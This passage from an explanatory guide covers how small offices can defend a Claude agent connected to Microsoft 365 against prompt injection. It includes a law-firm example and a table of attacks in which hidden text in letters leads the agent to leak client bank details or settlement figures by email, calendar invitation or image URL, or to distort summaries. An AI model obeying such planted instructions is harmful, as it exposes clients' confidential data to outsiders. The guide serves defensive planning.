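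CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% without the protection. Hossain and colleagues built a simpler safeguard that tracks which files an agent used to make another file. Blocking the actions it flagged reduced the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

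CaMeL may suit office post less well than it suited those tests. The planning model has to write the steps before anyone reads the letter, so the design works for filing and drafting but not for an instruction like "deal with whatever this letter needs". Someone also has to write the rules in code. A small office can't do that, but it can ask a vendor whether the part of the product that reads a letter can also choose which tools to use. If so, the office is relying on the model's training, filters and the limits the office has set.

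### Handing the work to a managed service provider

A managed service provider can do the Microsoft part of the setup better than most owners. It can create the agent's account, remove old sharing links and stop the mail program from loading external images. It can also monitor some later activity, using Microsoft's sign-in records to see when the connector used someone's account, and Claude's event stream to see which tools the agent used and whether a person approved them.

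The provider's usual security software will record much less of the agent's activity. Anthropic lets an office run such software alongside tasks on the office's own computers, but not alongside tasks in the cloud, which Team customers can use for Cowork by default. So a provider that promises to "monitor everything" may see almost nothing the agent does unless it has set up the event stream. Even then, the provider needs a contact at the office whom it can call about anything odd.

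Outsourcing adds a risk, because a provider often holds administrator passwords for all its clients, and an attacker who breaks into the provider may reach every one of them. In July 2021, criminals spread ransomware through a flaw in Kaseya's remote-management software, which many providers used. Kaseya estimated that the ransomware reached up to 1,500 businesses, most of them customers of those providers. An attacker with the same kind of access today could also give each client's agent broader permissions.

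A small office can reduce this risk by splitting control of Claude's write tools, which need both the Microsoft administrator's consent and a setting the Claude owner controls. If the provider administers Microsoft and the office keeps the Claude owner's account, a thief who breaks into the provider can't simply turn on automatic sending. The thief could still read the mailboxes directly, so the office should also ask how the provider protects its administrator accounts and whether it uses a separate one for each client.

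A provider is probably still worth having for an office that can't write rules or read logs, as long as the contract covers the agent's log and sets a deadline for the provider to call the office.

### A four-lawyer firm, before and after

Suppose a firm of four injury lawyers first connected Claude to Microsoft 365 in mid-November 2026. The senior partner linked their own account, which has access to every case, and set the email and calendar tools to Always allow, so nobody has to approve a reply. Each morning before anyone arrives, a scheduled task reads the partner's inbox, files the letters and answers the simple ones.

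The firm then blocks every tool that sends, forwards or invites, so the agent can only file and draft. It also gives the agent its own Microsoft account, which can open one case's mail folder and the matching document folder. The office manager sorts the morning's post by case. When the agent has finished with one case, the manager clears its drafts, moves its access to the next case and starts a new session, so nothing carries over.

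| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for all clients' bank details | The agent can search every case and email the answer | Blocked, because the account opens one case |
| Hidden text asks for this client's settlement figure | The agent can email it | The agent can only put it in a draft, which a lawyer may or may not catch |
| A calendar invitation carries the figure to an outsider | Possible | Blocked |
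| The figure is in the web address of a picture in a draft | Possible if the mail program loads outside pictures | Still possible until the firm turns those pictures off |
| Hidden text changes a date or weakens a summary | Possible | Still possible |
| A thief steals a lawyer's password | The thief can read the mailbox and files | Unchanged, since the thief doesn't need the agent |

The new arrangement protects very well against a stranger who wants many clients' data. It protects less well against the opposing driver, because the settlement figure is in the one case the agent can open. The firm can fix this by keeping its settlement and strategy notes in a folder the agent's account can't reach. The lawyers would then have to write settlement letters without the agent's help.

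Access limits will not prevent misleading summaries, so the firm could require its lawyers to read the originals of court filings and expert reports, and let them rely on summaries for routine letters.

The main burden is the office manager's time. If sorting takes half a minute a letter, 40 letters take 20 minutes a day, much less time than the agent is likely to save four lawyers. Moving the agent's access between dozens of cases would take far longer, so the firm would probably use the agent only for the few cases that get the most post.

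### Will staff go round the limits?

An employee frustrated by tight limits can paste a client's letter into a personal chatbot, where the firm has no log and the contract is weaker. Surveys show that staff already use unapproved AI, but not how much of that use results from tight limits.

Evidence from programmers shows that constant requests for approval drive people to remove protections. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests when short of time.

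This is a good argument against constant approval requests, but a weaker one against limiting the agent's access. Blocking the agent's sending tool doesn't interrupt anyone, and a lawyer who already reads every letter before it goes out loses little by also pressing send.

Once the Microsoft administrator has approved the connector, anyone in the office can link their work mailbox to their own Claude account, even a free one. The administrator can prevent this by turning on "Assignment required" for both parts of the connector and assigning only the agent's account. This setting is a useful substitute for Anthropic's own control over outside Claude accounts, which comes only with an Enterprise plan. It won't stop someone from downloading a file and uploading it elsewhere.

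A firm needs rules that people can remember and an approved tool that is good enough to use. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* gives staff seven short points of advice, such as connecting only the folders a task needs and stopping the agent if it opens files nobody mentioned. A four-lawyer firm could adapt these in an hour and add the name of the person to ask when a limit gets in the way. If lawyers complain that the agent can't see the firm's standard letters, the owner can connect that folder at little risk, because it contains no client secrets.
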